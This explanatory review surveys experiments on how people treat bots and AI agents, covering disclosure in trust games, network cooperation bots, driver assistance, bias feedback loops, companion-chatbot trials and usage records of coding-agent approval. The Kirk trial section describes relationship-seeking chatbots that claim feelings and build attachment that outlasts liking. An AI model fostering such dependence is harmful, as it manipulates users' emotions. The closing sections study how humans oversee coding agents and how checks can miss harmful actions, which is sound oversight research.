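In round 1, the person returns 5 points less than expected. The belief about people falls by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. With hidden identities, the belief about bots also falls, by 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, although no bot has played yet. In round 2, the bot returns 8 points more than expected. This raises the belief about bots by 2.4 points and the belief about people by 1.6, which more than cancels the fall in the belief about people in round 1. After three rounds, the two beliefs are 1.6 points apart with hidden identities and about 4 points apart with icons.

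In this example, misattribution slows learning without stopping it. If the selector invests in both kinds equally often, the gap between its two beliefs closes by (0.3 − 0.2)/2, or 5%, of its remaining distance to the true gap each round, on average, when identities are hidden. With icons, it closes by 0.3/2, or 15%. After ten rounds, the selector has learned 40% of the true difference between bots and people when identities are hidden and 80% with icons. After 18 rounds, these figures are 60% and 95%. The selector would fail to learn the difference only if the wrong rates were as large as the right ones.

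Jiang and colleagues fitted the model, in which selectors hold separate beliefs about people and bots, to selectors' stated beliefs. They compared it with a simpler model in which selectors hold a single belief about all candidates, and tested both on groups left out of the fitting. The two-belief model predicted better only when the software showed which candidates were bots. When the software hid this, outcomes with each kind of partner changed selectors' beliefs about the other kind. When icons identified the bots, disappointment with people hardly affected beliefs about bots, though in Study 2 the bots' generosity still improved selectors' opinion of people somewhat.

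The model assumes that selectors learn only from the candidate they invest in. But in the game they also saw what the other candidate would have returned, and when they kept their points they saw both returns. The estimated rates may therefore reflect learning from the other candidate as well as misattribution.

### Disclosure under repeated choice

Icons changed the selectors' choices in Study 2 over the course of the game. The shares of rounds in which the selectors kept their points can be calculated from the other two columns.

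| With identities shown | Chose a bot | Chose a person | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two rounds | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Second half | 54% | 39% | 7% |

These figures understate the reversal because selectors could choose between a person and a bot in only five-ninths of the rounds. With random matching, two-ninths of the threesomes contain two human candidates and another two-ninths contain two bots. Assuming selectors kept their points equally often whatever the pairing, in mixed threesomes they chose the bot 29% of the time and the person 60% of the time early on, then the bot 60% and the person 33% in the second half.

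Selectors avoided bots at first, even though they did not expect to earn less from them. In the first two rounds they expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.1 from people, a difference that was not significant. By the last round they expected 18.2 from bots and 13.4 from people. They still underestimated the bots by 1.8 points, but their choices had improved. On average they earned 2.7 points less than the best choice would have earned them, compared with 3.9 points less in the groups where identities were hidden.

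Selectors may have lost their initial reluctance to choose machines, or they may have kept it but decided that 5 extra points outweighed it. The choice shares are compatible with both explanations. If the reluctance remained, selectors would again favor people when a person and a machine offered equal returns.

Human candidates returned less in the later rounds, which made up for receiving fewer investments and kept their earnings steady over the ten rounds. Returning more might have helped them as a group, since selectors chose human candidates more often in groups where those candidates returned more. But candidates had no individual reputations, so a generous one would have given up earnings to improve a reputation that all the human candidates shared.

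### What shorter and longer tests would have found

When selectors could see which partners were bots, they sent 41% of their investments to bots in the first two rounds and 58% in the last five. At the average returns in these groups, the early choices would earn a selector about 14.5 points a round and the later ones about 15.8. A company that ran this experiment for only two rounds to decide whether its assistant should identify itself as a bot would have missed this change. It would probably have compared the 41% with the 50% that went to bots over the whole game when identities were hidden, and concluded that the assistant should not identify itself because disclosure drives people away from the more generous partner and costs them money.

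The two-round result would be useful for an assistant that most customers meet only once, but misleading for one they use regularly, because bots later overtook people. The evidence for this reversal is not overwhelming, since both people's early lead and bots' later lead only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.038 and 0.045), but the same pattern appeared in new groups in Study 3.

Study 3 also shows that ten rounds were too few to answer some questions. With identities shown, human candidates now earned less in the second half of the game, so returning less no longer made up for the investments they lost. With identities hidden, bots were chosen more often in the second half (50% of choices, against 41% for people), whereas neither had an advantage in the ten-round version.

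This lead with hidden identities arose mainly because selectors invested in people less often than in the first half. They also kept their points more often. Jiang and colleagues warn that persistent errors about partners could make people less willing to invest at all. However, the two shares imply that selectors kept their points in only about 9% of the later rounds, so the withdrawal was small. Selectors with less accurate beliefs did keep their points more often, but this does not prove that the errors caused the withdrawal, because a selector who has just been cheated by a candidate has both a large error and a good reason to stop investing.

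### One-shot evidence on disclosure

The early avoidance of bots agrees with a much larger one-shot experiment. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five games without feedback between games. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide on behalf of one player, who still received the payoff. Where the researchers disclosed this, the other player made one choice in case a person decided and another in case ChatGPT did.

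In the trust game, 74% of participants entrusted money to a person and 62% to ChatGPT. In the prisoner's dilemma, 56% cooperated with a person and 49% with ChatGPT. Results in the other three games were also worse with ChatGPT, and earlier experience with it did not significantly reduce the effect. When participants didn't know who was deciding, they behaved as they did towards people. Asking for both choices side by side may have enlarged the difference by drawing attention to whether the partner was a person or ChatGPT.

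Dvorak and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in repeated interactions, where people could correct their misconceptions. But some of the distrust was justified, because ChatGPT returned little in the trust game, even though it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Repeating the trust game would probably have lowered people's trust further. Jiang and colleagues' bots gained from disclosure because they were generous. The same icon would have helped selectors learn to avoid a stingy bot.

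Experience does not always overcome the first reaction. In the 50-round experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, the penalty for disclosing that a partner was a bot never faded, and a senior author told Scientific American that people "just stuck to their prejudice". Those participants had a single partner throughout, whereas selectors could choose between a person and a bot in just over half of the rounds. This may explain why the results differ, but no experiment has varied it alone.

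### Limits of the partner-selection experiments

Only the people in these groups could adapt. The bots received no information about earlier rounds or their rivals' messages, so they could not learn which replies won investments. A commercial agent might learn this. Unlike sellers on a platform with customer ratings, the human candidates could not build individual reputations. Ratings might have let the most generous people keep their share of the investments.

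The results may apply to models other than GPT-4o. When Jiang and colleagues gave the same instructions to other language models, all of them wrote longer messages than people did, and all but one small model returned more points. This is evidence of how such models behave when they are given no strategy. An agent told to maximise a company's profit would behave differently. Because selectors learn about bots as a group, a greedy bot could also benefit for a while from the trust that generous bots had earned.

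Players in a group influence one another, so the statistical tests compare 15 groups per condition, not 150 independent people. With so few groups, a study can miss moderate effects, such as a small change in how generous people are when bots are present.

The first two studies appeared in the conference paper, but the 18-round study has come out only as a preprint. The *Human-AI Cooperation* page on co-author Iyad Rahwan's website still lists the full work as a preprint. No other research group appears to have published a replication.

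### The disclosure duty in the European Union

Many companies can no longer freely choose whether to disclose their bots. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots and other interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI by the start of the interaction. Mondaq's *Is It A Bot?*, a legal briefing, explains that the only exception is when this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The exception would cover a coding assistant that only professional developers use, but not a helpdesk chatbot that users could mistake for a person.

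Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *European Commission Press Release* (2026), a summary by the law firm Seyfarth. The European Commission's guidelines on the article are not legally binding. Lawmakers gave providers of some existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but this extension does not cover the duty to identify a chatbot.

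Mondaq's *Using AI In Your Business?* advises repeating the notice during long conversations. It also says that AI agents must name the person or business they act for at each new interaction. The icons in the partner-selection game showed selectors only whether a candidate was a person or a bot. If selectors also knew which business was behind each bot, they could learn to trust one company's agents and avoid another's, and a greedy bot could not benefit as easily from other bots' good reputation. None of these experiments tested such a label.

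## Experiments on groups, networks and later behaviour

An agent can change how people treat each other as well as how they treat the agent. A generous agent might make the people on a team more generous with one another, or give them an excuse to do less. A test of one person with one agent cannot show either effect because it involves no other people.

A bot may influence its neighbours, who then influence theirs, so even group members with no tie to a bot can't serve as an untreated comparison. Experimenters therefore randomly assign whole groups to include bots or not, and compare the two sets of groups. This requires many participants, because each group provides one independent observation. In groups of 16, a thousand participants provide only about 60.

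### Noisy bots in a colouring game

*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) reports an early experiment of this kind, which used a colouring game. The researchers recruited 4,000 people and placed them in networks with 20 positions. Each player chose green, orange or purple, saw only the colours of direct neighbours and could change colour at any time. The group had five minutes to reach a state where no two neighbours shared a colour, and its pay depended on how fast it got there.

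A group can get stuck even if every member plays sensibly. Suppose two neighbours are both green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. If either changes colour, they will only clash with a different neighbour, so neither has a reason to change. To break the deadlock, someone has to make a change that looks useless and passes the clash to a neighbour who may be able to resolve it.

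In the treated groups, three bots replaced three people. The bots normally chose the colour that reduced clashes with their neighbours, but they picked a colour at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time, depending on the condition. They occupied the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones or random ones. Of the nine combinations, only bots with 10% noise in the best-connected positions made a significant difference. The median time fell from 232.4 seconds in the 30 groups without bots to 103.1 seconds in the 20 groups with this combination.

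The p-value for this result is 0.015, and a strict correction for nine comparisons would require a value below 0.006. Two other findings make chance a less likely explanation. Among the groups without bots, those whose best-connected members made an occasional bad move solved the game most often. Shirado and Christakis also told 340 new players on 20 matched networks about the bots, and these groups were about as fast.

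The bots changed how people played with each other. When the bots had 10% noise, the best-connected human players played more randomly and those at the edge of the network less randomly. Clashes that had become stuck ended sooner, even between people with no tie to a bot. Yet the noisier the bots were, the less satisfied players were with their neighbours. An evaluator who relied on satisfaction ratings would therefore have preferred the bots without noise, even though those bots did not speed up the group.

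The bots in this experiment acted randomly only a tenth of the time, and they improved coordination only in central positions. Han and colleagues cite the experiment more broadly, as evidence that a small fraction of randomly behaving bots can improve coordination.

### Bots that rearrange ties

In the colouring game, everyone wanted the same outcome. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) instead studied groups in which people could gain by free-riding. Each group had 16 people in a network and played for 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end. In each round, a player either paid 5 cents per neighbour to give each of them 10 cents, or paid nothing. Players had to make the same choice for all their neighbours, so they could single out a neighbour who paid nothing only by cutting the tie between them.

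After each round, the software gave a few randomly chosen players the chance to make or break a tie. In most treated groups, each person also had one bot neighbour. In one condition these bots played tit-for-tat, and in the others they always cooperated. Some of the cooperating bots also offered their human neighbour an extra chance to change a tie with another person, which the neighbour could decline. Each condition had eight groups.

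| What the bots offered | Cooperation rate at the start | Cooperation rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a random tie | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new tie to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to drop a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Dropping defectors helps because it raises a cooperator's payoff. A cooperator with five neighbours, three of whom cooperate, pays 25 cents and receives 30. After cutting a tie to one defector, the cooperator pays 20 cents and still receives 30, so the gain doubles from 5 cents to 10. Cooperators in these groups formed clusters and gradually came to earn more than defectors. Offers of new ties to cooperators had the opposite effect, because they often connected a cooperator to another defector.

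The offers to drop defectors raised final cooperation by 43 points compared with the groups without bots. Random offers raised it by 32, so most of the gain did not require the bots to identify defectors. The 19-point rise within the best condition probably exaggerates the effect a little, because these groups happened to start with the lowest cooperation, and unusually low starting values tend to move back towards the average.

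Bots that cooperated but offered no changes to ties did not stop the decline, nor did bots that played tit-for-tat. This resembles the limited effect of unconditional helpers in some of the mathematical models, though each bot had only one neighbour to influence.

Shirado and Christakis then tried a single bot with five ties. It suggested that people cut ties with defectors, and once someone had only cooperators as neighbours, it introduced that person to another cooperator. This raised cooperation significantly above the level in groups without bots. By the later rounds, the bot was making introductions more than half the time, although introductions had failed when bots made them indiscriminately from the start. A designer who tested each tactic only on its own would have discarded introductions.

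### A planner that learned which ties to recommend

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) replaced hand-written rules with a neural network. This "social planner" learned by trial and error in games with simulated players, whose behaviour the researchers had fitted to data from human groups. They then tested the planner on groups of 16 people, who played 15 rounds with the same payoffs as in the tie experiment. The planner's inputs were the whole network and everyone's last choice, and people could reject its recommendations.

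| Recommendations | Groups | Cooperation rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None, fixed network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random | 13 | 57.0% |
| A rule that clusters cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Cooperation averaged 69.5% at the start, and only the learned planner improved on that. The clustering rule, modelled on Shirado and Christakis's approach, separated cooperators from defectors, but this only slowed the decline in cooperation. Rewiring again beat a fixed network, so the result is a partial replication at best. The games were half as long as theirs and a central planner replaced the bots, and either difference might explain the weaker result.

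The learned planner often connected defectors to cooperators early in the game, and later it increasingly recommended cutting such ties. It almost always recommended cutting ties between two defectors. By round 10, a typical defector was still connected to a few people, almost all of them cooperators. Defectors never earned less on average than cooperators, so lower earnings do not explain why people switched to cooperating. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform played a part.

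The bots that introduced people to cooperators failed because they could only add ties, so cooperators accumulated more and more defecting neighbours. The planner also removed ties, which limited how many defectors each cooperator had to support.

Three further experiments narrowed down the cause of the planner's benefit. The first tested a simple rule that imitated the neural network planner's pattern. The rule's chance of recommending cutting a tie between a cooperator and a defector rose from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last, and it worked as well as the neural network in 14 new groups. In the second, a planner produced about as many ties as the neural network but ignored what people had chosen, and cooperation declined. In the third, a planner created as many ties as possible, and cooperation collapsed. So the benefit came from who was connected to whom, and a designer can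 obtain it with a rule that people can read.

### When a machine removes the need to give way

A machine can affect how members of a group get along without being a member itself. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied driver assistance in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. Pairs of people steered small robot cars over the internet towards each other on a single-lane track for ten rounds. Leaving the road slowed a car, and a slower arrival meant a smaller bonus. The fairest and most profitable arrangement was to take turns giving way.

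Some cars braked automatically before an obstacle, giving drivers more time to decide. Others swerved automatically at the last moment. The points below are made up to illustrate how automatic steering changes the game.

| Player's points | Other driver goes straight | Other driver gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Give way | 6 | 6 |
| Go straight, manual car | 0 (crash) | 10 |
| Go straight, automatic steering | 7 | 10 |

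A driver in a manual car scores more by giving way if the other driver won't, while a driver with automatic steering scores more by going straight whatever the other driver does. Two drivers who both go straight earn 7 points each, but they would average 8 each if they took turns giving way.

Each combination of car and messaging had 15 pairs. In half of the conditions, drivers could send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". The table shows the share of rounds in which one driver gave way as part of a sequence of turns.

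| Car | No messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic steering reduced collisions, so it would have passed a conventional safety test. But one driver gave way to the other in only 4.7% of rounds, compared with 34.6% when drivers steered manually and could not send messages. Allowing messages did not help, because drivers with automatic steering rarely sent any.

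The percentages are less precise than they look, because each is a share of 150 rounds and a single pair that takes turns throughout contributes ten of them. Four such pairs would be enough to produce the 24.7% for manual cars with messages. None of the 30 pairs with automatic steering took turns, which is still a striking contrast.

In another condition, 15 pairs drove with automatic steering for five rounds and without it for the next five. Shirado and colleagues report that the damage to reciprocity persisted in the rounds without automatic steering. A test that covered only the first five rounds would have missed this effect on how people treat each other after they stop using the machine. Five rounds without it are too few to show whether these pairs would eventually have recovered.

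### Acting through a machine or alongside one

Handing decisions to a machine does not always reduce cooperation. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), each member of a group of six started with 40 units, and the group had ten rounds to collect 120 units from its members. If the group fell short, everyone had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept.

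When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person chose a ready-made program to play for them, 13 of 15 did, and when they set the program's rules themselves, 7 of 8 did. Delegating forced people to commit to a plan before they could be disappointed by the others. But the advantage disappeared in hybrid groups of three people and three programs, even though the programs came from groups that had reached the target. Judging by the numbers of participants in successful and failed groups, 11 of 16 hybrid groups succeeded, about the same rate as for people alone.

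These differences are based on very few groups. If two more human groups had succeeded, the human success rate would have been 83%, compared with 87% for delegation. Domingos and colleagues also took the human groups from an earlier experiment instead of assigning people to all conditions at the same time.

In the hybrid groups that failed, 80% of participants thought the people had contributed more than the programs, when the programs had contributed marginally more. Even in successful groups, 48% thought the people had contributed more. As in the partner-selection game, participants could not tell people from machines and gave the machines too little credit. If group members act on such beliefs in their next task, a machine that did its share could still make them less willing to cooperate.

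### How one agent affects trust in the next

Experience with one machine can also spill over to interactions with another. In *The Effects of Past Experience on Trust in Repeated Human-Agent Teamwork*, Hafızoğlu and Sen (2018) analysed data from 200 people who each played two five-round games with different software teammates. In each round, both teammates chose how many words to transcribe without knowing the other's choice, and the team earned a reward only if the total reached a set number.

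The first teammate did at least half of the work for 98 people and shirked for the other 102. Everyone then played with a second teammate that predicted how much the person would do and aimed to do the rest. After one round with it, people whose first teammate had done its share rated their trust at 4.33 out of 5, and those whose first teammate had shirked rated it at 4.11. The gap was about a third of a standard deviation and shrank over the following rounds.

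The first teammate's effect on people's ratings was fading, but the effect on how much work they did persisted. In the first round, the two groups did similar shares of the work. In the second, people who had had a good experience did 53% of it and those who had had a bad one did 59%. In the fifth round, the shares were still 52% and 58%. People who had met a shirker also earned less over the whole game.

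The second teammate may have helped this difference persist. It did less when it expected the person to do more, so a cautious player would see it contribute little and feel that their caution was justified. Using a teammate with a fixed contribution would show how long the caution lasts without this reinforcement. The experiment shows that good and bad experiences lead to different levels of trust, but it had no group without a first teammate, so Hafızoğlu and Sen cannot tell how much the good experience raised trust and how much the bad one lowered it.

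### How bias can grow in a loop

Repeated interaction with a machine can also change how people judge things unrelated to it. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in stages in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

Glickman and Sharot briefly showed people sets of faces and asked whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. People leaned slightly towards "sad", and a neural network trained on their answers leaned further in the same direction. New participants then judged such sets, saw the network's answer and could revise their own. Over time, even the answers they gave before seeing the network's leaned more towards "sad".

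The second stage can occur even though the network learned only from people, because a system trained to predict the most likely answer can turn a slight tendency into a strong one. If people call a certain kind of ambiguous picture sad 53% of the time, a program with no other clue will be right most often if it always answers "sad".

Glickman and Sharot also ran the same sequence with people in place of the network, and bias grew significantly less. Other people's answers were less biased than the network's, and participants gave more weight to answers they believed came from an AI. The researchers could separate these two influences by showing some participants the network's answers labelled as human.

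How far the bias can grow depends on whether the machine keeps learning. Suppose people start with a bias of 2 points, the machine triples it to 6, and people then move halfway towards the machine, to 4. If the machine stays the same, people's bias can rise to at most 6 points with continued use. If its developer retrains it on their new answers, the machine's bias rises to 12 and people's rises to 8. In the experiment, the network did not learn from the people it had influenced, so the findings establish each step of the loop but not how many times it would repeat. A loop can also benefit people, and Glickman and Sharot found that an accurate algorithm improved people's own judgements.

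### From simple bots to language models

Adding a bot to a group also adds connections, which can change the outcome whatever the bot does. *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* says this may explain part of the benefit it found. The colouring experiment avoided the problem by putting bots in people's places. The tie experiment had control groups with the same number of bots but no recommendations, and McKee and colleagues matched the number of ties in a separate test. Without such controls, a group experiment shows that adding the bots made a difference, but not whether their behaviour caused it.

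Random assignment cannot show whether the same effects would appear outside a game. In the tie experiment, players knew only whether someone had cooperated, and the bots always had correct information about it. A real recommendation system would sometimes misclassify a cooperator as a defector and advise people to cut ties with that person. Shirado and Christakis also warn that tighter clusters might encourage groupthink, which a game about contributions would not measure.

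One follow-up tested whether the artificial setting affects behaviour. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) had 120 pairs drive either physical robot cars or virtual ones, with or without automatic steering. People communicated and reciprocated more with the physical cars, so a purely virtual game may understate how well people get along. Automatic steering again made people more self-interested, and this effect outweighed that of realism. This second experiment supports the main finding of the driving study, though some of the researchers worked on both.

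The evidence on bots in groups still comes mainly from programs with a few fixed rules, and the study of group creativity leaves language models to future research. *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI* (Shirado, 2025) lists a newer experiment on cooperation between groups, in which a language model suggests messages for people to send but isn't a member of any group itself.

A language-model agent in the tie experiment could offer people a chance to drop a neighbour and also explain why, describe what others had done, or try to persuade a defector to cooperate. Its effect might be larger than a simple bot's, or smaller if people resented the advice. Experimenters could test this by giving two sets of groups identical recommendations and letting the agent add its own words in only one set.

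## Trials and usage records over weeks and months

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes, and the researchers chose what people did with the AI. Some habits take longer to form, such as turning to a chatbot every evening or no longer reading what a coding assistant is about to do.

Researchers can study the habits people form with an agent over weeks or months through randomised trials or usage records. In a trial, they randomly assign people to different versions of a system and follow them for weeks. If the groups differ at the end, and similar people dropped out of each, the version probably caused the difference. Usage records, the logs a company keeps of what its customers do, cover far more people, who use the system for their own purposes. But these people decide for themselves how to use it and when to stop, so researchers can rarely tell from the records why their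 behaviour changed.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) enrolled 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Participants talked with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta. The researchers changed its manner with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Adding the vector made the chatbot "relationship-seeking", so it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant. The researchers tested five strengths, from −1 to +1, with about 400 people each. A steering vector suits a long trial better than a written instruction because users can't easily talk the model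 out of it.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters or British policy with a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. The relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the distant ones rose by 0.19. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about the seventh week, but the trial lasted only four weeks, too short to tell whether they would. Participants found the two kinds of chatbot about equally helpful throughout.

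Developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations. Kirk and colleagues conclude that these ratings overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run.

To measure attachment, participants were asked every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and across all versions it rose by about 2 points a week. Over the same period, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues see this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which researchers have also found in addiction.

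The rise in sadness came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They may have been reacting to the end of the study rather than becoming steadily more attached. Asking the same question in the fourth week of an eight-week trial would help separate the two explanations.

The same problem affects an estimate of how many people are at risk. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more person will show this pattern. But they based each person's trend in "wanting" on only four weekly ratings, the last of which was unusually high.

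### Which effects needed more than one conversation

To find out what repeated conversations add, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 other people had a single conversation. The table shows how much higher people scored with the relationship-seeking versions than with the distant ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | One conversation | Four weeks of conversations |
|---|---|---|
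| Intention to seek companionship from AI | +1.3 (not significant) | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +0.9 (not significant) | +4.9 |

Both effects therefore seem to require repeated exposure. However, participants in the four-week trial answered right after their last conversation, while those in the other trial answered about a month after their only one, so a single conversation might have had an effect that faded before anyone measured it. Kirk and colleagues also did not assign people to the two trials at random, though they recruited both groups from the same pool.

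A test of behaviour avoids the difference in timing because it came at the end of each participant's last or only session. Participants could use some of their own time to say goodbye to the chatbot. After four weeks, 44% did so. The odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in the shorter trial. In the four-week trial, the rate varied with the chatbot's warmth and was highest with moderately warm versions. Warmth had no such effect in the shorter trial.

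Moderate warmth also produced the most attachment and the strongest interest in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues compared the versions of their chatbot with 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as warm as their chatbot at a strength of 0.28, fairly close to the 0.5 at which these effects peaked.

Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no discernible effect on mental health or social life. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out all but a very small average effect over this period. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, so they may have missed a benefit rather than suffered harm.

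### A trial that lost most of its participants

In the four-week British trial, 91% of the people who had at least one conversation finished the trial, and this share did not differ between versions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day American trial that only 981 of the 2,539 people enrolled (39%) completed. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

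The trial randomly assigned people to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. That made nine groups, with about 109 people in each at the end.

Fang and colleagues excluded people from the trial who skipped the daily task three days in a row, sent fewer than ten messages per session on average or answered the weekly surveys too late. They also excluded anyone who did not keep to the assigned way of communicating. This last rule mainly affected the voice groups, because voice accounts still allowed typing while text accounts had no voice function.

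The remaining groups were similar in size, but they may have contained different kinds of people. For example, if sociable people left the text group because typing bored them, and equally many shy people left the voice group because speaking aloud embarrassed them, the text group would end up shyer. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's loneliness and social life at the start, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

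The study's main comparison has another weakness. At equal daily usage, people with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower (about 0.15 standard deviations) than people who typed on a 1-to-5 scale of emotional dependence. But they also used ChatGPT longer, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener to use ChatGPT than most of the text group, while six minutes was ordinary for the voice group. Comparing the groups at equal usage could make typing look more harmful even if it had no effect on dependence.

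Across all nine groups, people who used ChatGPT longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. Since nobody assigned the amount of time, these problems could also have led people to use it longer. For example, someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may become lonelier and so chat more.

These findings concern how long people used the chatbot each day, not how many weeks they used it. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, so their baseline includes any dependence that formed in that week. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

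A trial that gives a comparison group another daily pastime can show whether people return to a chatbot more than to that pastime once nobody is asking them to. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which some participants used a companion chatbot for three weeks and others played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers checked how much people in each group were still using the chatbot or playing the games.

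### Heavy users of ChatGPT

Most participants in the American trial did little more than the required five minutes a day. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenAI's own records to learn about people who choose to use ChatGPT much more than that. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, such as users seeking support or expressing affection.

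Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the share of each day's conversations that contained a given emotional sign. Most lines were flat or sloped slightly downward, but the signs became more common in a small group of users, an increase that an average over all users would have hidden.

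The way people entered the sample may explain some of the downward slopes. People qualified if they were among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on any one day. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours after a break-up might enter the sample that day and return to normal the following week. Their emotional conversations would then decline even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. The 14-day minimum also removed people who had soon lost interest.

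Phang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the increases came from the model's behaviour or from events in people's lives. The records contained little information about the users, and the researchers thought it wrong to experiment with people's emotional well-being without their consent. They therefore combined the records with the 28-day trial. In both studies, emotional use was concentrated among a few people and very heavy use went together with signs of dependence, but neither study shows that heavy use causes dependence.

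### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Usage records also show how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code on a user's computer. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval for all actions.

New users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20% of their sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and this share rose with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between two user messages), compared with 5% for new users.

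Automatic approval rose gradually, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of growing trust. But Anthropic also notes that some users may only have been changing the default because they preferred greater independence. The most experienced users were also unusual, and may have been readier to rely on an agent from the beginning. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the study in February 2026, so to reach 750 sessions by then, a user had to start about five a day.

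### A rising share without any change in behaviour

The share of users who approve everything can rise even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose 100 people start using an agent. Twenty always approve its requests automatically, and all 20 stay. The other 80 never do, and half of them leave because the constant requests annoy them. The share who approve everything rises from 20% to about 33%.

| | Always approve automatically | Never approve automatically | Share who always do |
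|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Later | 20 | 40 | 33% |

The share has risen from 20% to 33%, although no one's behavior has changed. This is survivorship bias, which arises when researchers draw conclusions only from the people who remain. If 50 of the 80 had left, the share would have doubled to 40%.

Comparing the same people at both times corrects this. Of the 60 people who stayed, 20 approved everything at the start, which is also 33%, so the apparent increase disappears. To measure how much of a rise in automatic approval comes from changing habits, an analyst should select the users who reached a certain level of experience and compare their later sessions with their first ones.

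Few records allow this comparison. Anthropic can link one person's sessions in Claude Code, but it cannot link the separate requests that other companies' agents send to its models, so for those agents it can only examine individual actions. A later Anthropic study of Claude Code is large, but its roughly 400,000 sessions come from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions per person. It is therefore better suited to comparing different people than to following anyone over time.

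### Less checking or better-targeted checking

Even if users approve more actions without looking, they may be just as careful as before. They may have learned which actions are dangerous and focused on checking those. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, and a user recognises every harmful action they check.

| How the user checks | Actions checked | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed |
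|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all actions, at random | 500 | 25 | 25 |
| A fifth of all actions, at random | 200 | 10 | 40 |
| The fifth that look most dangerous | 200 | 40 | 10 |

A log of approvals would look the same for the last two users, even though one misses four times as many harmful actions as the other. To tell the two users apart, an evaluator has to know which actions were harmful.

The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns as users gain experience could result from a switch to automatic approval, even if users don't watch more closely. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they have less need to interrupt than users who approve everything automatically.

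Experienced users' turns may also contain more work. If a new user's turn has 10 actions and an experienced user's has 30, the rates work out to 5 and 3 interruptions per 1,000 actions. Experienced users would then interrupt more often per turn but less often per action. These action counts are hypothetical, but Anthropic found that the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026.

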